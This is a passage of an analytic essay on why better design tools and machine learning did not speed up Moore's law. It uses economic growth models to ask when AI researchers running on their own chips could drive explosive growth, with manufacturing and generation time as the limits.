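### Design was only one step

A design tool is useful as soon as it works, but a new node, or manufacturing generation, arrives only when all its elements are ready, according to ITRS. One late material or machine therefore delays the whole node. Engineers then have to raise the yield, the share of finished chips that work, before the process makes money.

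Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, 9 for design and 15 for everything else. Even software that made design instant would only shorten the cycle to 15 months, making progress 1.6 times as fast. If each generation doubles the transistor count, the doubling time would fall from 24 months to 15 and stay there, because there would be no design time left to save.

The table shows what happens if design time instead halves with every generation.

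| Generation | Design (months) | Everything else (months) | Whole cycle (months) | Speed compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 15 | 19.5 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 15 | 17.3 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 15 | 16.1 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 15 | 15.6 | 1.54 |
| Limit | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1.6 |

Growth is super-exponential at first, but it soon settles into an ordinary exponential because 15 months of each cycle don't shrink. If those months also halved each time, the cycles would take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years.

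The factor of 1.6 is also an upper bound given these numbers, because engineers design the next chip while others are still developing the process that will make it. If developing the process takes the full 24 months, instant design doesn't shorten the cycle.

The slow part of manufacturing is developing the next process and building plants for it, not producing individual chips. ITRS noted that production takes weeks and its timing is fairly predictable, whereas design and verification take months or years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. The company said in 2024 that three plants in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion.

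Such costs give manufacturers another reason not to introduce nodes faster. A company that spends $20 billion on a plant needs years of sales to earn the money back, and if nodes arrived twice as often, each would have half as long at the leading edge. ITRS warned that manufacturers would struggle to recover their investment if designers could not use all the available transistors. Better design tools may therefore have helped a little to keep nodes on schedule, by making customers willing to pay for them.

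Changes in the pace of Moore's law mostly followed events in manufacturing, from the coordinated roadmap of the 1990s to Intel's delays after 2014, as we would expect if manufacturing set the pace. This makes manufacturing the best-supported explanation for the law's steady pace, but it does not explain why manufacturing itself did not speed up, since computers also helped process engineers.

### Checking the design became the largest job

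Software may speed up some tasks so much that the remaining ones take most of the time. In chip design, the main example is verification. A circuit with 100 one-bit storage cells has about a million trillion trillion possible states, and each additional cell doubles the number. Modern chips have millions of these cells. Engineers who reuse a block don't have to design it again, but they still have to check that it works with everything around it.

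SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* puts verification at about 70 percent of project time, a share that had hardly changed since 2008. Even design engineers spent 49 percent of their time on it. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* from Verification Academy, a training site run by the tool maker Siemens, gives a lower figure of roughly half. Both draw on the same series of industry surveys, and it isn't clear why they differ. Neither shows verification taking a growing share of the work since 2008.

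The surveys also cover whether projects finish on time and whether the first version of a chip from the factory is good enough to sell. If it isn't, engineers have to correct the design and send it back for a "respin".

| Survey | First version good enough | Project behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of earlier surveys | About 30% | About two thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
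| 2026 | 5% | Most |

The figures for 2022 come from Siemens, those for 2024 from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and the 5 percent from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The 5 percent represents about 16 of the 320 participants who worked on such chips. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that in 2024 the organisers changed how they recruited participants. Some of the fall from 24 to 14 percent may therefore be due to who answered, but this does not affect the fall from 14 to 5 percent.

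Respins are slow because checking a corrected design means manufacturing the chip again, which takes three to four months. A chip that needs three attempts spends 9 to 12 months in the factory, plus the time engineers need to find and fix the errors. Faster layout software can't recover much of that time.

Some respins happen for reasons other than poor checking. Some large chip makers plan for as many as four, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and companies that make chips for their own use may budget for them. Wong and colleagues report that a three-month delay to an AI chip can cost billions of dollars, so it may be worth sending an imperfect design to the factory early. Other errors come from human misunderstandings. Frank Schirrmeister of the tool maker Synopsys attributed 70 percent of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification.

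The kind of error has changed too. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block passes its tests but the finished product fails, because hardware, software and power management interact in ways that no team checked. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such problems, but its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, cautions that the surveys do not show what caused the decline.

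Verification explains well why better layout and synthesis software did not make projects much shorter, but it explains the steady pace of Moore's law less well. For most of the past 20 years, around 30 percent of first versions succeeded even as chips became far more complex, so engineers got better at verification about as fast as it got harder. The success rate fell sharply only after the pace of new nodes had already slowed.

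### Companies used the gains for other things

Even if better tools could not bring the next node forward, companies could use them to get more out of the current one, for example by designing more chips. Matt Graham of the tool maker Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, because they wanted specialised chips for different products. They were not hiring enough engineers to match, so each engineer had to work on more designs. Transistor counts on leading chips do not measure this kind of progress. The rush may also help explain why so few first versions now work.

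Better tools could also help designers limit power use. The ITRS expected portable devices to use no more power from one generation to the next while the amount of logic in them grew exponentially. A designer who uses a better tool for this produces a much better phone chip, but not one with more transistors.

Buyers also had less reason to want faster doublings than the transistor counts suggest. ITRS cited a consumer electronics rule of thumb that a product's usefulness grows linearly while its transistor count grows exponentially. If each doubling adds about the same usefulness but costs more to design, a company may prefer a cheaper chip or a second product.

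If this explanation is right, broader measures of the industry's output should have grown faster than transistor counts. They may have, but nobody seems to have combined the number, variety, cost and power use of chips into one measure that would settle the question. The explanation is also incomplete. The first company to sell a new generation of memory chips could earn a lot, so chip makers would surely have used better tools to speed up the doublings if they could. They used the gains for other improvements partly because manufacturing limited how fast transistor counts could double.

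### Weak links

Economists have a general way to describe work in which fast progress on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this formula, leaving aside constants:

**output = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))**

Each Y is the amount of one task that people or machines complete. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task gives only a finite output.

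The formula is easiest to understand when σ is one half, because it then becomes:

**1/output = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …**

If each Y is the speed of a step, 1/Y is the time it takes, and the formula simply adds up the times. The 24-month chip cycle is therefore a weak-link model with a σ of one half. Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of total costs:

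**gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))**

Design takes up 9 of the 24 months, or 37.5 percent, and the formula gives the same gain of 1.6. For the American economy, Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links more restrictive. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by 2 percent if σ were one half and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. If machines became infinitely good at half of all paid work, output would rise by 18 percent with a σ of 0.3 and more than triple with a σ of three quarters.

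Chips provide some of the evidence for a low σ. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, we would expect companies to have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

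### Weak links in research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same idea to research. As machines take over some tasks, the researchers concentrate on the rest, which speeds up the part of the work that is holding everything back. In the long run, the equations that Aghion and colleagues derive amount to this:

**growth of the technology = returns ratio × (growth in the number of researchers + a/(1−σ))**

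Here *a* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If *a* is 5 percent and σ is 0.3, automation has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 7 percent a year. This effect stays constant even as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero. Automating research at a constant rate therefore produces steady exponential growth. Growth would accelerate only if machines took over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate.

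This is close to what happened in chip design, where software took over one task after another for 40 years without bending the curve upward. The returns ratio of about five for chips may also be too high, because it is calculated as if growing research effort produced all the progress. If automation contributed as much as the growth in effort did, the true ratio would be about half that.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's two co-authors, shows that if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, making its machines 1 percent better speeds up research by 1 percent multiplied by the machines' share of spending. For Intel, where computing for chip design took 2 to 8 percent of the research budget, this implies a feedback strength of 0.02 to 0.08. But better chips improve only the servers, not the software licences, and the servers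 took less than 1 percent of the budget, so Yudkowsky's implied guess of about 0.01 may not have been far off.

The rule applies only to small improvements. When changes are large, weak links make worse tools slow research more than better tools speed it up. If computing takes 8 percent of the budget and σ is 0.3, infinitely good computers would speed up research by about 13 percent under Jones's equations. Computing that cost 27 times as much, a rough estimate of the effect of going back ten years, would slow research to less than half its speed. This slowdown is probably overestimated, since engineers would do some of the tasks in other ways.

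### How fast would growth accelerate?

Jones and Tonetti built a model of the whole economy in which machines help to produce both goods and new ideas, and the ideas lead to further automation. To calibrate it, they estimated how quickly machines have improved compared with people doing the same kind of task. Machines improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across American private business and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

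They also calculated how much less the economy would have grown if companies had kept improving the machines they already used but had stopped giving machines new tasks. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950. The computer industry would have lost only 20 percent of its growth between 1987 and 2017, though that figure covers a shorter period and is about making computers, not chip research.

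These estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum difference for private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In the version of the model based on private business, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the version based on the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In an updated version from Charles Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

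### What happens when no weak links remain?

Weak links restrain growth only while people still have to do some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and their results depend on whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If machines can never do 5 percent of them, infinitely good machines for the other 95 percent raise output less than fourfold when σ is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes.

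In the version based on private business, the growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, whether machines eventually do all the tasks or people keep 3 percent of them forever. A long period of steady growth is therefore poor evidence about what happens after machines take over the last task. This limits what anyone can conclude from Moore's law, since people were still doing essential work the whole time it held.

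Some critics think the model makes the transition too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Charles Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in the model help all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back.

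The history of chip design suggests that directing research in this way isn't enough, because each bottleneck that Intel removed exposed another. The remaining bottlenecks could also be much harder to remove than the earlier ones. For example, software could take over layout far more easily than it could take over the development of a new manufacturing process.

Coey's suggestion that AI could act as a digital worker is a bigger challenge to the model. Jones and Tonetti assume that the human workforce grows by 1 percent a year, but a company could add digital workers as fast as it could buy computers to run them. Chip design software took over only particular tasks, and companies still had to hire engineers for the others.

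Even digital engineers would have to wait for physical processes. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a chip requires them, while almost every stage of software development takes place on a computer. In the 24-month example, enough digital engineers might cut the 9 months of design to almost nothing. To shorten the other 15 months, they would have to find faster ways to develop manufacturing processes, build plants and make the chips.

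## Under what conditions would the same process grow hyperbolically?

In the simplest model, chip progress becomes hyperbolic once each doubling of transistor counts raises researchers' output by more than it raises the effort needed for the next doubling. Human engineers with better computers never reached this point, since companies had to keep adding researchers to hold the pace steady. Researchers who ran as software on the chips probably would reach it. Even then, growth could head towards infinity only if each cycle of the feedback loop took less and less time, and cycles that include building chip factories can't keep getting shorter.

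### An equation for research

Many models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

**increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

For chips, A is the number of transistors on a chip, L is the effective number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ is 1, but less than that if λ is lower, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

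The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers increases the transistor count by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If β is 1, they add the same number of transistors every year, which is linear growth. Between 0 and 1, they add more transistors each year but a shrinking percentage.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

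**percentage growth = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β**

This rate is constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. When the number of researchers grows by *n* percent a year, L^λ grows by λn percent. A^β grows β times as fast as A does. Setting the two equal gives the steady rate:

**steady growth = λn/β = returns ratio × growth in the number of researchers**

Under this equation, growth also tends to return to this rate. If technology improves faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly than companies add researchers, and progress slows. Progress speeds up again if technology improves more slowly, because the number of researchers then grows faster than ideas get harder to find. This is one answer to Yudkowsky's question of why problems should get harder at the same rate as people get better at solving them. The two rates can differ at first, but growth adjusts until they match.

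The adjustment is slow, however. Suppose new software had suddenly doubled every chip researcher's productivity. With the values for chips below and a λ of 1, growth would have jumped from 35 to 70 percent a year. It would then have fallen to about 52 percent after six years and 40 percent after twenty. Chips would eventually have been about five doublings ahead of where they would otherwise have been, but growing at the old rate. No such jump happened, which suggests that better tools helped gradually.

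### The returns ratio for chips

Bloom and colleagues estimate that transistor counts grew 35 percent a year and research effort grew 6.8 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives a returns ratio of about 5.1, so β/λ is about 0.19. Their other ways of counting the industry's research give ratios between 4.6 and 7.3. Counting only Intel's research gives 2.6, though that mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up.

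The ratio λ/β doesn't depend on how much work researchers duplicate. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and get a β of about 0.2. If λ were 0.75, the same data would imply a β of about 0.15, and the ratio would still be 5.1.

With these values, a fixed number of researchers would have made transistor counts grow roughly as the fifth power of time instead of exponentially.

Ideas got harder to find much faster in other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the American economy and between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat. The economy's returns ratio is about 0.3, so doubling its research effort yields less than a third of a doubling in productivity.

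A chip's transistor count may overstate how much useful computing a company can buy. Transistors per dollar of Intel's manufacturing costs doubled only about every four years from 2002 to 2012. If research effort grew at its average rate in that decade, the returns ratio was about 2.5. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a higher estimate, with each doubling of hardware research bringing about five doublings in calculations per dollar. Forethought expects a lower ratio in future, partly because this estimate is based on all research spending, including spending on equipment that AI researchers would not replace. All these estimates are still well above 1.

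### Adding better tools

The equation has so far treated a researcher in 2014 as no more productive than one in 1971, apart from the growing difficulty of the problems. To include better tools, we can replace L with effective labour:

**effective labour = L × A^φ**

Here φ is the feedback strength. The growth equations become:

**percentage growth = δ × L^λ ÷ A^(β−λφ)**

**steady growth = λn ÷ (β − λφ)**

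Feedback therefore offsets some of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.3 and the number of researchers grows by 6.8 percent a year. Without feedback, technology doubles about every three years. It doubles about every two years if φ is 0.1, and about every year if φ is 0.2. Growth is exponential in all three cases, so better tools can triple the growth rate without making it rise over time.

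When φ reaches β/λ, which is 0.3 in this example, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. If companies keep adding researchers, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. Above 0.3, growth is hyperbolic even with a fixed number of researchers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general rule for loops with several links. A loop's strength is the product of the *elasticities* along it, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by one percent. If only one technology accumulates, its progress accelerates without outside help when the strengths of all its loops add up to more than 1.

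For chips, one such loop is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, with strength 1 − β. Cunningham and colleagues say this strength is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, but it is about 0.8 for chips according to Bloom and colleagues' figures. The loop through design tools would then have had to add only about 0.2 to bring the total to 1.

That loop could still have fallen short because the strengths of its links multiply, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak, however much the chips improve. Suppose that chips with one percent more transistors speed up simulations by 0.5 percent, and that simulations one percent faster raise the industry's research output by 0.02 percent. The feedback strength is then 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01.

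### Why the data can't separate feedback from difficulty

The steady growth of chips reveals only the difference between β/λ and φ. Dividing both parts of the formula by λ makes this clear:

**steady growth = n ÷ (β/λ − φ)**

Since growth was 35 percent and *n* was 6.8 percent, the difference between β/λ and the feedback strength must be about 0.19. If the tools gave no feedback, β/λ was 0.19. If the feedback strength was 0.5, β/λ was 0.69, which means ideas were getting harder to find much faster. Both cases produce the same Moore's law with the same number of researchers. The β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues report therefore already includes whatever help researchers got from better computers.

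The difference matters a great deal if software later replaces the researchers. The assumptions behind the table are that λ is 1 and that doublings take two years when the software takes over. From then on, the number of computers it runs on stays fixed, and its output doubles each time A doubles.

| Past feedback strength (φ) | Implied β/λ | Years per doubling if tools had never improved | Years for the second doubling by software researchers | Infinity after |
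|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 4.7 years |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.15 | 4.7 years |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 5.2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 7.1 | 1.62 | 10.5 years |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 9.1 | 1.86 | 28 years |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 11.2 | 2.13 | Never |

The argument that computers were already improving themselves works best if the old feedback was very strong. In that case, ideas must have been getting harder to find very quickly, and researchers who doubled their output with each generation might not keep up. The threshold is a past feedback strength of about 0.81, at which chips would have taken around ten years per doubling if tools had not improved.

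Yudkowsky's guess implied a strength of 0.01, and Intel's spending on computing for chip design suggests 0.02 to 0.08 at most. Both figures are far below 0.81. They are not measurements, but it is hard to see how the feedback could have been ten times stronger than the budget share suggests. This is the best reason to think that the steady record of human engineers is weak evidence about engineers who are software.

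### Feedback through money

Revenue from better chips can also speed up research by funding more of it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for computing grew so fast that companies found it worth hiring ever more researchers despite their falling productivity. If so, growth in A partly caused the growth in L.

Suppose that money from chip improvements caused all of the growth in research effort. Effort rose by 6.8 percent a year while transistor counts rose by 35 percent, so one percent more transistors led companies to add about 0.19 percent more research. Added to the feedback from tools, this would exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The two must match because growth was steady, and stronger total feedback would have made it accelerate. If some of the hiring had other causes, such as general economic growth, the feedback through money was weaker and could not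 have kept chips growing exponentially by itself.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of feedback in one model. Advances in each research sector aid research in others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

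The economic loop would be much stronger if companies could buy researchers as they buy equipment. A chip company in 1990 could spend more on salaries, but it couldn't quickly increase the number of trained engineers in the world. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that models based on Jones's equation generally produce explosive growth once people can turn output into additional labour.

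### Researchers who run on the chips

The calculation behind the last two columns of the table is an illustrative derivation, not a forecast. Forethought uses the same steps for AI systems that make AI software more efficient. It begins with a fixed number of computers, C, whose total research output is proportional to A:

1. Effective labour is C × A, so φ is 1.
2. The increase in A per year is δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β).
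3. Since δ, C and λ are fixed, the increase is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).
4. Percentage growth is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β).

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns ratio is above 1, because percentage growth then rises as A does. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows even though the researchers keep getting more productive.

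With the chip figures, each doubling needs 14 percent more effort than the last, but the researchers do twice as much work in the same time. Each doubling therefore takes 57 percent as long as the one before (1.14 ÷ 2). If the first takes two years, the next three take 1.14, 0.65 and 0.37 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 4.7 years. If automation drove as much of the past progress as growing research effort did, the returns ratio is only about 2.6. The doublings would then take 5.8 years in total, so even an error this large would delay the explosion by only about a year.

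The assumptions matter far more. The researchers must be able to do every task, including physical ones, and must get new chips as soon as they are invented. Both exponents must stay the same as chips become millions of times denser. Output must also double with each doubling of transistors, which would not happen if half of each new chip had to stay off to avoid overheating.

The last assumption can be relaxed somewhat. If past tools gave no feedback, each doubling only has to make software researchers more than 14 percent more productive for growth to accelerate. The threshold rises with the strength of past feedback, because some of the new gain only replaces help that human researchers already got.

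Growth also depends on whether better chips make researchers faster or more numerous. Yudkowsky remarks in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Since the mid-2000s, chips have improved mostly by adding cores, which would let a company run more researchers at once but not necessarily run each one faster. With a λ of three quarters and the same returns ratio, each doubling would take 66 percent as long as the last, and the curve would reach infinity after 5.8 years.

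Duplication might be worse in a rapid expansion than it was historically. Bloom and colleagues point out that doubling research within one year could cause problems that a gradual increase would avoid, and the λ in the chip data reflects four decades of gradual growth. But if λ was 1 historically and there was no past feedback, λ would have to fall below 0.19 to stop the acceleration. With λ that low, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by less than 14 percent.

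These calculations all assume that researchers become faster or more numerous, not smarter. Yudkowsky considered speed and numbers the less interesting part of the problem, since a chimpanzee given a hundred years still can't do what a person does in ninety-five. If software researchers also became better thinkers, growth could be faster than the model predicts.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Yudkowsky

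Computer scientists had studied loops like this long before economists applied Jones's equation to them. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) discussed machines that would eventually work on their own improvement. In the model that Forethought draws from this work, AI systems provide all the labour behind Moore's law. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

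This is the chip calculation with a β of 0. It assumes that a fixed number of researchers, working at a constant speed, would keep Moore's law going forever. The growth in research effort since 1971 shows this is wrong, but correcting the assumption only increases the time to infinity from 4 years to 4.7.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the idea as equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), W stands for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. Every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. When a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

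**dW/dt = V = e^W**

The left side is the rate at which W increases. The solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. For a Moore's law with two-year doublings, one unit of time is about 2.9 years.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) considers a quantity x that grows at the rate x^((n+1)/n). When *n* is 1, the exponent is 2 and x reaches infinity after one unit of time, which surprised Moravec. A larger *n* brings the exponent closer to 1, but x still reaches infinity, after *n* units. The exponent for chips, 1 + λ − β, is about 1.8, which gives an *n* of 1.24. With an exponent of 1.1, x would reach infinity after ten units, or about 29 years.

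Moravec also found that Moore's law doesn't have to be exponential for the loop to explode. Forethought reports that he first worked this out for two simple cases. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n* times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the original time, and the total time grows without limit. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 times the original time. With a first generation of two years, infinitely many generations would fit into 3.3 years. The dividing line between these two outcomes lies just above *n* times as fast.

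Yudkowsky reached the same equation as Moravec's first one in 2008:

**dy/dt = e^y**

Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced, and t be ordinary time. Yudkowsky assumed that computer speed grows exponentially with y rather than t, because researchers make progress by thinking and experimenting. Once the researchers run on their own chips, they experience time at the speed of the computers, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the fixed date C.

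In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the chip researchers, their customers and their investors all run on the chips, so companies can keep adding researchers at the old rate as measured in their own accelerated time. This version requires the whole economy to speed up, but unlike Solomonoff's, it doesn't require ideas to stay equally easy to find.

It also allows for setbacks. Yudkowsky imagined that Moore's law would stall in 2020 and that engineers would need ten years of work to restart it. If the engineers' minds had been running on their own chips since 2008, with chip speed doubling every 18 months of the engineers' time, they would be thinking 256 times as fast when they reached the problem, and their ten years of work would take two weeks for everyone else.

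Yudkowsky's method does not always produce an explosion. He applied it to whatever curve one expects research to follow, and a curve that flattens permanently still flattens permanently. If robots did not speed up along with the researchers, one would have to use the rate at which robots and sensors improve instead of the speed of computers.

### Why the loop has to get shorter

These equations treat feedback as continuous, so researchers benefit from every improvement, however small, as soon as they make it. In Yudkowsky's equation, for example, chip speed reaches infinity after 26 months if Moore's law starts at a rate of one doubling every 18 months. If researchers have to finish each doubling before they get faster chips, the doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and chip speed reaches infinity after 36 months.

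The gap can be much larger. In Forethought's 2026 analysis, the crucial quantity is *generation time*, the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. Suppose that a technology starts at 2 and improves at a rate equal to its own square. If feedback is continuous, it reaches infinity after half a year. If each round takes a year, the technology grows like this:

| Years | Level of technology | Average doubling time in the past year |
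|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 3 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |
| 5 | About 10 trillion | 17 days |

This growth is much faster than exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero. But however steeply the improvements grow, it can't reach infinity in finite time while the generation time stays above some positive minimum, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

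Forethought proves that a curve made of such steps reaches infinity at a finite date only under two conditions:

- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The improvements must add up to more than any fixed limit.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of the time of the first, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The improvements soon become enormous, but the rounds shorten too slowly for A to reach infinity in a finite time. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/*n* to A. The improvements keep shrinking, but A still reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of the first round.

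Forethought concludes that strong feedback should normally produce growth that is super-exponential but never reaches infinity. An example would be growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months, with the rate continuing to rise by 10 percentage points a month. In Jones's equation, by contrast, all growth that keeps accelerating without additional researchers or computers is hyperbolic.

This makes it hard to recognise hyperbolic growth from a short stretch of data. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a feedback loop may be strong enough to accelerate at one time but not later, for example if AI improves only one of two essential parts of a process.

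### Could chips follow such a curve?

The loop through chips has several generation times. Forethought estimates that bringing new technology into existing factories and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months, while building new factories takes years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements usually have to wait for manufacturing and construction.

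With the chip figures, hyperbolic growth from software researchers would require successive generations to take 24, 13.7, 7.9, 4.5 and 2.6 months. The fifth is shorter than the three to four months a wafer spends in the factory. If no generation can take less than four months and each one doubles the transistor count, growth eventually becomes exponential, with a doubling time of four months. The count would double about 21 times in ten years, as many times as it did between 1971 and 2014.

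A minimum of 12 months would allow almost nine doublings in ten years, compared with five at the old pace. So how far the acceleration goes depends mainly on how much researchers can shorten the manufacturing steps. They might also use their extra thinking time to make each generation more than twice as dense as the last, though American memory makers ran into delays when they tried to move ahead too quickly.

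Faster progress in chip density would not immediately give the researchers more computing, because they run on chips that companies have already installed. Suppose their data centres contain the last 60 months of chip production, with each month contributing the same amount of computing. If a new design doubles the computing per chip, the first month's production replaces only one sixtieth of the stock, so total computing rises by less than 2 percent. That is far below the 14 percent needed to offset the difficulty of the next doubling.

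The effect is larger when a company is expanding quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, so a month's deliveries make up about a tenth of the total. Even then, a twofold improvement in new chips would take more than a month to make the researchers 14 percent more productive. Software is different because a company can copy a better program onto all its existing computers.

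If robots could build and run the factories, production would become part of the loop. Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, which would be enough for exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became too hard to extract. Forethought puts the chance that this loop would accelerate by itself at about 80 percent, and the chance for chip technology at about 65 percent. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation.

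Physics also limits how far chips can improve. Forethought estimates that today's kind of chip technology could improve about 100-fold, or between six and seven doublings. Chips that used close to the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information might be a million times better than today's, which is about 20 doublings. Some designs that avoid erasing information could conceivably go further.

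At one doubling every two years, a 100-fold improvement would take about 13 years. On the idealised hyperbolic schedule, it would take about four and a half years, and the last doubling would take less than a month. The returns ratio would probably fall well before then, since the remaining improvements would be the hardest. Researchers might find a new kind of chip with more room to improve, but it would need new manufacturing equipment, and the first generation would again have to wait for someone to build the factories.

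## Has machine learning changed the pace of chip design?

Machine learning has improved parts of some chips and has probably made design cheaper, but there is little evidence so far that it has made new generations of chips arrive sooner. The best results on real chips are improvements of 10 to 14 percent in particular parts, equal to about five months of progress under Moore's law. A tool can produce a better chip, reduce the work of designing it, or shorten the time until it is ready, and separating these effects makes such claims easier to judge.

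### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip places the macros in a chip's layout, which are large blocks, such as memories, that sit among the small gates. The macros' positions affect wire length, and therefore how fast the chip can run and how much power it uses.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score which of them work. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the procedure:

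1. The program divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the small gates into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros on the grid, one at a time.
3. A simpler method then positions the clusters as if the wires were springs pulling them together.
4. The program estimates the length of the wires, how tightly the parts are packed, and how many wires compete for the same space. It combines these into a cost.
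5. The network gets a higher reward for a lower cost, and training makes it more likely to choose similar placements next time.

In the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, the formula is:

**cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion**

Simulated annealing, which Intel used for the 386, starts from scratch on every chip. AlphaChip can first train on earlier chips, much as a program can learn Go by playing many games. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on one open-source processor, a network without this earlier training needed 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained one achieved in six.

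Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues presented the method in *Nature* in 2021. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in power, speed and area. According to Data Center Dynamics, they also claimed that it saved thousands of hours of human effort on each generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The six hours replaced weeks or months of work on one step, but that does not mean the whole chip was finished weeks or months earlier.

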